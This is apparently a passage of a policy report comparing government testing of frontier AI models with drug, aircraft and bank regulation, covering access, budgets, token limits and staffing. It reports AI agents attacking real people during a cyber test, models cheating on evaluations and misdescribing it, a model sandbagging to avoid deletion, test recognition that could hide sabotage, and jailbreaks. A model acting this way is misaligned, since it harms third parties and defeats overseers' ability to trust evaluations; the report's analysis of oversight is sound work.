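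When the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff in five units, only one of which was for AI safety. The others had jobs such as supporting European AI research and enforcing the rest of the EU's AI law.

These budgets are small for the number of models tested. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. That is roughly 15 a year, so AISI would have £4.4 million per model if it spent its whole budget on testing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. At 20 a year, its budget allows at most $500,000 for each, about a ninth of the fee a company pays the FDA to review one new drug. Both AI figures are upper limits because AISI and CAISI also do research.

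### What developers hand over

In May 2026 the US center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center can therefore ask five of the leading developers for models before release.

The center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), outlined the terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research, and work in classified facilities. Developers frequently supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Otherwise, testers might see little but refusals and couldn't tell what the model would do for someone who got past its safeguards.

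NIST didn't mention the developer's own test records or the model's weights, both of which testers might also want. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A tester with the weights could run the model on government computers for as long as necessary, examine its internal workings, and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. A tester who uses the model through the developer's interface can do much less of this, and the developer can cut off access at any time.

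Developers have a good reason not to share their models' weights with governments, since spies could steal the extra copy. But Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said in October 2026 that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

AISI's access is similar and in some ways deeper. Beaumont reported that Google DeepMind has agreed to share data with it. In July 2026, AISI described its attempts to defeat the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models, so it has examined some of the companies' internal defenses as well as the models.

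Anyone can download open-weight models, so testers can study them without permission. AISI tested several for hacking ability and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But testers usually get these models at the same time as everyone else, and after that nobody can recall the copies.

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power. Developers share models with AISI because they find its tests useful or want to stay on good terms with the British government. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help the industry develop good practice and says it does not want to impose requirements.

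### The 17 days in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Drawing on Politico's reporting, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

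If a model can find new ways into computer networks, a government will reasonably want to fix its own first. But the US could have done that while AISI ran its tests, unless it thought AISI might leak the model or its findings.

The White House reversed the decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the September 24 news report of the request and the October 11 report of the reversal. AISI was probably without one model, Mythos 5.1, for longer, because Anthropic had already held it back before the first report.

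Seventeen days is a long time at the current pace of releases. Kelly reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had launched three models between them on September 22. AISI kept publishing research during the gap. On September 28, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. But a test can't influence the decision to release a model that is already on sale.

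The episode also showed that AISI's access depends on a foreign government as well as on the developers. Drug, aircraft and bank regulators didn't have that problem with domestic products, because the firms had to deal with them directly. The most important developers for AISI are American, and a British law requiring access might not help much if the US government told them to refuse.

### Up to 30 days

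President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer can ask whether its model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

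The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release as news reports often say, so the government may have more than 30 days before the public gets the model.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum. A developer who offered one week would comply with the order, though the framework may ask for more. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

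Developers and governments rarely publish how long a test lasted. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. The report didn't single out government testers, but it suggests that 30 days might be long by industry standards.

Thirty days contain about 21 working days, or 168 hours per person. The FDA spends an average of 7,849 staff hours on a novel drug, so a government that wanted to match this in 30 days would need

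7,849 / 168 ≈ 47 people

working on a single model. AISI could perhaps manage that for one model at a time, but CAISSI almost certainly couldn't. AI tests need less human labor per trial, because software can run hundreds of attempts overnight (although the amount of computing allowed for each attempt changes the results). People still have to design the tasks, fix the ones that don't work and read what the model did.

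Unlike FDA reviewers, AI testers who need three more months will normally finish after the product has gone on sale.

### Stopping a release without a finding

The order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval of AI models. The White House has held models back anyway.

On a Friday in June 2026, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw its most advanced models, citing an undefined national security concern. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic tried to find out what the concern was, because the Commerce Department had reviewed and tested one of the models, Fable, without finding significant problems. Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a Commerce Department directive. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the administration made that request later the same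 month, and that chief executive Sam Altman told employees this was "not our preferred long term model".

Government officials even approved customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models one at a time. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst, who calls the US arrangement a soft compliance system. It is formally voluntary, but Ji thinks a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that a model is a security risk.

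The US government therefore has some power to withhold a model, but it has used that power without any clear connection to its tests. Officials may have had better evidence about Fable than the Commerce Department's testers did. If so, they didn't share it with Anthropic at first, and outsiders couldn't judge it. A developer that can pass the government's tests and still have its model withheld has less reason to help with them.

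### The secret standard

Executive Order 14409 also created the standard for its own tests by telling the Treasury, the military and the Department of Homeland Security to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass the threshold. The benchmark doesn't cover biological weapons or models that act against their developers' wishes.

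The White House announced in early August that its AI framework was finished but wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). More than ten companies discussed it with officials at the White House on August 4, and some of those present thought they might need another meeting to settle the details.

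Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that officials told the companies the framework would not apply to open-weight models. Nobody can withdraw these models after release, so testing them early would be especially useful. The exemption is easier to defend if open models stay several months behind closed ones, because the government will then already have seen similar abilities in a closed model.

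There are reasonable arguments for secrecy. A benchmark made of realistic attacks could teach people how to carry out those attacks. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to score just under the threshold, much as a bank that knows the Fed's models can buy assets that look safe under those models. Developers may also reveal more to testers who keep what they learn confidential.

But these arguments apply mostly to the test questions. The government could publish who has to be tested, what happens to a model above the threshold and how a developer can appeal, without helping attackers. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups on the left and right want the framework published. The companies at the meeting know roughly what to expect, while most open-source developers do not.

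For questions that must stay secret, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, check the standard and the assessments. These centers already do classified work and don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The centers' review would use up some of the 30 days, but it would add the outside check that the framework lacks.

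### Unpublished results

The Fed kept its stress-test models secret for years but published each bank's results. In its AI testing, the US government keeps both the standard and most of the results secret.

In June 2026, officials told CAISSI to stop publishing reports on models while agencies put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The halt came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center was expected to keep testing and share its findings inside the government.

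The halt seems to have had at least one exception. In July, AISI published a joint assessment with the US center of how well Kimi K3, a Chinese model, could hack. The two found that it trailed the leading closed American models. That finding may well be correct, but the White House would also have wanted it, so its publication doesn't show that the center could publish an unwelcome finding. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

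The center reports informally to the White House, which makes this worse because the officials who receive a finding could also decide whether anyone else sees it. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among those who ordered the publication halt, and his office made the request to keep models from AISI.

There is still a case for closer ties to the White House, where officials decided in June to hold back the models. If the testers had reported there, their results might have counted for more. As of August, Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shared the lead on AI oversight. Reporting directly to the White House could help a tiny center get their attention. This arrangement would be easier to accept if the center could publish its conclusions without White House permission.

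### A safe place to test

AISI also needs somewhere to run dangerous tests. On July 28, 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent in a test involving two cyber ranges had used its internet access to propose malicious code to a real open-source project. It had also created fake identities to pressure the project into accepting the code, but a maintainer refused.

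AISI stopped the related tests within an hour of the alert and then reviewed all 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents had taken unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases little more than human vigilance had prevented it.

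AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and they hadn't broken out of their virtual machines. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider this access as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made it look as if the task couldn't be solved by the intended route. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests, and several teams rebuilt the test environment with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defense agency. They restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how they design tests. On October 1, AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing, though it had more security work to do.

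If the pause began on the day of the incident, it lasted about nine weeks, more than twice the 30-day period in the US order. AISI had the same staff and budget throughout and had access to new models for most of that time, but it couldn't run its most realistic hacking tests because it had nowhere safe to run them. A government that plans to test frontier models therefore has to pay for secure facilities as well as testers, and keep improving those facilities as the models get better.

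Those facilities also affect the quality of the evidence. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an AI agent inside one of its isolated environments worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite precautions. A model that can tell who is testing it may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

### What the EU can demand

The European Commission has legal powers that AISI and CAISSI lack. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include most frontier models. It can:

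- demand documents from a developer, including records of the developer's own tests
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so
- require access to the model through an interface or by other technical means, including its source code
- order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model

A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the limit would be €300 million. If AISI had held powers like these, the White House couldn't easily have settled the matter with a phone call, because American companies that complied with its request would have risked a large fine.

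However, the Act doesn't create approval regulation, so a developer can release a model in the EU without waiting for the Commission to evaluate it. The Commission may evaluate a model only to check whether the developer is following the rules, when documents aren't enough to determine this, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may have no right to examine a model that AISI has been testing for weeks.

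A shortage of staff may limit the Commission more than the law does. The AI Office has about 140 people, most of whom have other duties, so it can't closely examine every frontier model. A right to see source code is little use without people who know what to look for. The Commission can hire outside experts more quickly than it can build its own laboratory, but they would also need a secure place to work.

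## What an AI test can show at a given budget

Even testers with full access to a model have to decide how long it may work on a task before they stop it. They usually set the limit in tokens, the short words or parts of longer words that a model reads and writes. In 2026 AISI showed how much this limit can change a result.

### Longer tasks at larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by an AISI team (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, covering software, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and hacking. Each model made at least five attempts at each task, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens depending on the benchmark. The team recorded how many tokens a model had used when it first succeeded, so they also knew its score at every smaller budget.

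AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's 71 narrow cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. Each task tests a particular hacking skill, and some took up to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped below 10 million would have missed about six tasks that the models could solve.

AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the leading models, this rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

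The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 2-hour one. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that on software tasks, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

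AISI knows that 2.5 million tokens is too few to show what the best models can do. It keeps that limit for tracking progress because it can then compare new models with old ones, and because without a limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate the length of task they can complete. But the limit also makes progress look slower. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, which would cut a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9.

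The effect was clearest on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that its performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

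Tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, because they involve more work. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt at each of 289 hacking and software tasks with the time a person would need. Its fitted relationship implies that an hour-long task takes roughly 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, though individual tasks vary a lot. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and in hacking those are probably the ones a government most wants to know about.

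Larger budgets barely raise scores on some benchmarks. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, all six models' scores leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points. On two software benchmarks, exceeding the largest budgets testers normally use added about one point or less. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

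Other studies have found similarly mixed results. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four AI systems kept improving up to 100 million tokens, though the gains shrank. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), bigger budgets helped on an offensive security benchmark but made no meaningful difference on a defensive one.

### A score on a rising curve

If a model solves a task after 8 million tokens, it would also have solved it with a limit of 10 million or 50 million. So raising the limit can't lower the share of successful attempts. If that share is still rising when the testers stop, their score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Some attempts they counted as failures would have succeeded with more tokens, and they can't tell which.

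AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a government had set its threshold for concern at 20%, the token budget alone would determine whether the model crossed it.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In this example, going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes 4.6 doublings, so each adds 25/4.6 ≈ 5.4 points. If that continued, reaching 60% would take another 5.6 doublings, or about 2.4 billion tokens. A tester can't keep doubling the budget for long.

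AISI has proposed a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more tokens no longer let the model solve harder tasks. A failure below that budget may only mean that the testers stopped too soon, while a failure above it is reasonable evidence that the model can't do the task, at least when run that way. AISI is still working on the definition and hasn't published figures.

McFadyen and colleagues offer a rough substitute. They treat a curve as nearly flat if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. On the narrow cyber tasks, all ten models they looked at were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were at 100 million. This measures average success rather than the hardest task a model can solve, but it suggests that even AISI's largest hacking tests have mostly been too small to establish what a model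 can't do. A budget large enough for older models may also be too small for newer ones, which get more out of extra tokens.

A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached the limit of its ability. On HealthBench, longer attempts barely helped, but splitting the same budget into ten separate attempts and counting the best one raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. A real user would need some way to recognize the best answer.

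Outsiders often can't judge how the token budget affected a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of scores on the five public benchmarks, and 42 of them (69%) gave no token limit.

### Money, staff and time

At a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing one model with five attempts at each of the 71 tasks would therefore cost about $3,550 (71 × 5 × $10). At AISI's recent pace of roughly 15 models a year, the annual cost would be about $53,250.

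Even if a model fails all five attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence (because 0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all failures. A limit of fifty million tokens may also be too low, since AISI mentions a test of rebuilding software in which a model used up to a billion. Assuming, as in the table, that cost rises in proportion to the token limit, an attempt with a billion tokens costs $200.

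| Attempts per task | Token limit | Attempts per model | Cost per model | Cost for 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 million | 355 | $3,550 | $53,250 |
| 5 | 1 billion | 355 | $71,000 | $1.1 million |
| 300 | 50 million | 21,300 | $213,000 | $3.2 million |
| 300 | 1 billion | 21,300 | $4.3 million | $64 million |

Even CAISSI, with $10 million a year, could easily afford the tests in the first row. Those in the last row would cost more than six times its annual budget for hacking alone. Testers can save some of this money with a tool described in AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which ends a series of attempts once the estimate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned attempts by 57% to 97%. But the tool is designed to collect more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, so it would probably save less on the rare successes that testers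 worry about most.

Staff time runs out sooner than money. Before publishing a capability result, AISI's staff review transcripts by hand to make sure the model didn't cheat. For its analysis of cheating, AISI ran 475 attempts per model, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). If a reviewer spent 20 minutes on each attempt, one model would take 158 hours, almost all the working time one person has in the US order's 30 days. At the same pace, 21,300 attempts would occupy 42 people for the whole period. Software can screen the transcripts first, but staff would then have to check that the screening is accurate.

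Calendar time is probably the tightest limit, because more money or staff can't extend it much. Testers can run hundreds of attempts side by side, but the steps within one attempt have to happen in order. If an attempt with 50 million tokens took a day, one with a billion would take 20 days at the same speed. That would leave 10 of the 30 days to read the results, which isn't enough to rerun the attempt if the task turns out to be broken. AISI complains that rapid releases leave less time for tests just as the tests are getting longer.

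The model can also change during the wait. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested couldn't complete Cooling Tower, an attack on a simulated industrial control system. AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. By May, AISI had received a newer version, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version may have been better, but luck could also have played a part, since even ten failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

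### Three hundred failed attacks

Besides measuring what a model can do, testers check its safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse dangerous requests. If 300 attempts to get past the safeguards all fail, then by the rule of three such attempts probably succeed no more than 1% of the time.

If testers try 300 times to get past a model's safeguards and fail every time, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. That would be a good result for a drug side effect that strikes patients at random, but it's a poor one for a safeguard, because attackers can keep trying. If the true rate is 1%, the testers had a 5% chance of seeing no successes, and an attacker who makes 300 similar attempts has a 95% chance of at least one.

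Attackers also don't choose their attempts at random. Suppose one kind of attack in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. Testers who sample 300 attempts at random have a 74% chance of missing the one that works (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). Their upper bound of 1% on the success rate of random attempts would be correct, since the true rate is 0.1%. But an attacker who finds the kind that works will succeed every time and can tell others about it.

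This is close to what testers see in practice. MLex reported in *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) that, as of December 2025, every model AISI had tested was still vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are ways of overriding a model's safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests.

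A statement about effort, such as "Five specialists worked for three weeks and didn't get through", would be more useful than one about rates because it gives a government some idea of who might succeed. It still doesn't rule out success by an attacker with more time or a better idea.

### When the model cheats

A rising curve gives a lower bound only if the successes are real, and all five models in AISI's July test sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of attempts, which would be about 67 out of 475. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others.

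When asked, the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in the reasoning they wrote while working, so asking them doesn't settle whether they cheated. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. That is also a negative finding, and it depends on how well AISI's reviewers and monitoring software detect cheating.

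A test can fail to produce a usable result if the model cheats. METR (2026), a US nonprofit that measures AI abilities, tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
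|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Because its independent test had failed, it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, the model's developer, to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

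Testers usually count cheating as failure, so that a model doesn't get credit for a task it didn't really do. But this can make a test miss a capability the model has. A model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly, and in a hacking test the shortcut may itself show fairly impressive hacking skill. It is more accurate to report those attempts as inconclusive.

### When the model recognizes the test

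Models are also good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of both and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each developer's closed models, the newest did best. Models may notice tests less often when nobody asks, so these figures are closer to an upper limit for that case.

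It's less clear how often models act on what they notice. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US policy institute IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test after seeing a note that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers, then deliberately failed. The note gave the model an unusually strong reason to fail.

More ordinary tests give mixed results on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Across the whole study, however, suspicion didn't systematically change outcomes. In one episode, a model guessed that it was expected to take a dangerous action as part of the test, and took it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift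 in Language Models* (2026) cites other work in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as usual.

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, this does little to weaken a finding that it has a dangerous ability, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks unless it cheats. Recognition is a much bigger problem for a finding that a model won't misbehave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four frontier models in simulated jobs at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case. But the two models they checked for test recognition could tell the simulation from real work when asked.

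Suppose an acceptable model always passes a simulated test, and a model that would sabotage real research has a 20% chance of recognizing the test and behaving well throughout. The dangerous model will then pass at least 20% of the time, however many simulations of this kind the testers run. A clean result can therefore reduce the odds of danger by a factor of five at most. If the odds were even beforehand, the chance of danger after a clean result is still about 17% at best.

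Nobody has a good estimate of that 20%. It could be close to zero for today's models, in which case clean results mean roughly what they seem to. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that recognition increasingly distorts tests for deception when the testers can't see inside the model. Apollo sells such tests and would benefit from better access, but the arithmetic supports its concern. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

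## What minimum resources the comparison supports

No government appears to have published a minimum for the staff, access or time it needs to test an AI model. Drug, aircraft and bank regulation can suggest one, though only roughly.

| | Drug approval (FDA) | Aircraft certification (FAA) | Bank stress test (Fed) | Frontier AI testing (UK and US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5,153 full-time equivalents | 1,300 to 1,500, plus manufacturers' delegated employees | About 150 in 2009; no published count for the annual test | More than 100 technical staff at AISI; probably under 40 people at the US testing center |
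| Access | Data on individual patients; inspections | Any record or test on request, but often only a form for delegated findings | Loan-level data every month or quarter | The model, often with safeguards off; no known right to its weights or the developer's test records |
| Time | About 8 or 12 months, after years of contact | 3 to 9 years | 10 weeks in 2009; now a yearly cycle | Up to 30 days under the US order |
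| Standard | Well-controlled trials; benefits outweigh risks | Every rule met; catastrophic failures about once in a billion flight hours | Enough capital left after a set recession | No pass mark in the UK; a classified one for hacking in the US |
| Power to refuse | Yes | Yes | Can limit dividends, buybacks and bonuses | None in law, though the White House has held models back |
| Funds | 77% company fees, the rest taxes | Taxes; manufacturers pay delegated employees | The Fed's own budget | Taxes: £66 million a year in the UK, $10 million in the US |

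The European Commission doesn't fit the last column, because it has stronger legal powers but few people to use them.

Government AI testing falls furthest short of drug, aircraft and bank regulation in the time available for testing, the standard of evidence and the power to refuse approval. Whether it also has too few staff depends on how many models they have to test.

### Effort per review

A staff-week is one person's work for a week, or 40 hours.

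| Review | Calculation | Staff-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One bank in 2009 | 150 people × 10 weeks ÷ 19 banks | 79 |
| One novel drug | 7,849 hours ÷ 40 | 196 |
| One aircraft type (the 737 MAX) | 110,000 hours ÷ 40 | 2,750 |
| One AI model at AISI | 100 people × 52 weeks ÷ 15 models | 347 if staff did nothing else |
| One AI model at the US center | 40 people × 52 weeks ÷ 20 evaluations | 104 if staff did nothing else |

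The bank figure assumes that everyone worked full time for all ten weeks. The drug and aircraft figures come from hours the agencies reported. AISI and the US center don't report hours, and both also do research, so their true figures must be lower. If testing takes a quarter of AISI's staff time, which is a guess, each model gets about 87 staff-weeks. That is slightly more than a bank got in 2009 and less than half of what a drug gets. On the same guess, the US center spends about 26 staff-weeks per model.

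AISI isn't badly understaffed by this measure, but the measure makes its staffing look better than it is. The FDA's hours leave out most of the work that makes a quick review possible, such as meetings before the application. The whole drug review workforce divided by the 157 applications of fiscal 2025 comes to 33 staff-years each, or about 1,700 staff-weeks, compared with the table's 347 staff-weeks per model for AISI's whole technical staff. But the FDA figure also covers monitoring thousands of drugs already on sale, a kind of work AISI mostly doesn't have.

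The other rows have similar problems. The MAX figure leaves out Boeing's 1,500 delegated employees, who made most of the findings. In 2009 the banks produced the first loss estimates themselves, for examiners who already knew the banks. An AI "model" can be anything from a new system to a modest update, and software does much of the testing. An agency's past effort may also have been too little, as it was for part of the MAX. These figures are precise enough to separate 80 staff-weeks from 2,750, but not from 120.

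### The 2024 estimates

Stein and colleagues estimated AI staffing in two ways. For several of their nine regimes, they counted the government employees who audit an industry and divided by its annual revenue. They then multiplied by $25 billion, the revenue of the US generative AI industry at the time. For medical devices this gives

1,207 staff ÷ $184.6 billion × $25 billion ≈ 163 people,

which they widened to a range of 100 to 200. Aviation gave 600 to 900, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants 1,250 to 2,000. Regulators that mainly oversee private auditors came out much lower, at under 30 for accounting. Because they thought AI might turn out to be as risky as aviation or nuclear power, with a few companies dominating the market, they concluded that a jurisdiction like the US or EU could need hundreds of auditors.

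"Hundreds" is plausible, but the ranges behind it are fragile. The nuclear figure is extrapolated from 36 people in a market of about half a billion dollars. Of the 1,822 people in the aviation count, 1,370 come from a service that mostly inspects airlines, pilots and repair shops. Counting only the 452 from the aircraft certification service would cut the estimate from about 720 to 180. Stein and colleagues call their numbers a first, simplistic estimate and note that an industry's size doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs.

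Their other method was to list the tasks in an audit and estimate the labor for each. In the main text, they estimate that a single threat would need up to a dozen auditors. Their estimate in the appendix is higher. It assumes the risks prove serious and covers one to three years after publication, which is the period we are in now. Each of four kinds of test would take 10 to 100 people for a month, and judging the results would take another 3 to 20. The total is 43 to 420 people for a month, or roughly 190 to 1,800 staff-weeks per model. The low end is about the staff time the FDA uses for a novel drug. The high end is unlikely because it requires all four tests to be as large as possible.

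Since 2024, AISI has roughly tripled in size. Tests now run for far longer, and AI agents have acted against real people during them, so a testing body needs security engineers whom the 2024 task list doesn't include. AI companies' revenue has also grown, which would raise the revenue method's estimate of the auditors needed even if nobody released more models. Yet there are still only about five frontier developers, by the count in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The number of models is therefore a better basis for an estimate than revenue.

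### Minimums for each kind of finding

The minimums below are judgments from the cases, for a government that tests about 15 models a year.

| Finding | Staff | Access | Time | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a hazard | About 5 specialists for each hazard | The model with safeguards off, and full records of each attempt | Up to a month | One failure that someone else can reproduce |
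| A named hazard did not turn up | About 12 testers for each hazard; about 225 people in the whole body | Also the final version, the developer's own test records and notice of every later change | About 60 days | Attempts, token limit and positive control fixed in advance |
| The model is safe enough for its use | Probably 500 to 800, with developers doing much of the checking | Also the weights, and data on how people use the model | Throughout development and after release | A stated limit on acceptable harm, which nobody has yet agreed |

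A small team can establish that a hazard exists. Three economists and two assistants exposed the flaws in the stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. One person could read all of a model's attempts from AISI's cheating test in about a month. Five people would also have time to design tasks and rule out false alarms. The early examinations of Silicon Valley Bank suggest that one generalist probably wouldn't be enough.

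The month isn't a strict requirement. A reproduced failure still counts if testers find it after the release, but by then it can't influence the release.

It takes much more to report that a hazard didn't turn up, because the reader has to believe that the testers would have found it. The figure of 12 testers comes from Stein and colleagues' main text. If each team works for a month and the government names five hazards, say hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons, sabotage of the developer's controls and failure of the model's safeguards, the labor is

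12 people × 5 hazards × 1 month = 60 staff-months per model,

or 260 staff-weeks. Fifteen models a year would then take 900 staff-months, which is 75 people working full time. Those testers also need colleagues who build the tests, keep them secure, study new methods and follow models after release. At the FDA, about 11 people do other work for every one who reviews an application. A testing body without thousands of old products to watch could manage with far fewer. Two for each tester would make 225 people in all, about twice AISI's technical staff and at least five times the US center's likely total.

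The 60 days are based on the length of the longest attempts. If an attempt with a billion tokens takes 20 days and testers have to fix a broken task and run it again, the two runs take 40 days. Another 20 seems reasonable to finish reading the results. Testers who had worked with earlier versions of the model could find the broken tasks sooner and might need only 30 days. The FDA gets the same benefit from discussing trials with a company before it runs them.

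The cases suggest what resources would be too few to find a model "safe enough", but they don't support a complete minimum. At the FDA's 33 staff-years per application, 15 models would need about 490 people. At the FAA's 53 staff-years for the MAX, they would need about 800, and the MAX was a derivative of an airplane that had flown for decades. Even 800 testers couldn't make the finding without a standard to apply, and they would need to keep monitoring the models after release, as the Vioxx case shows for drugs.

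### Would the minimums have prevented past failures?

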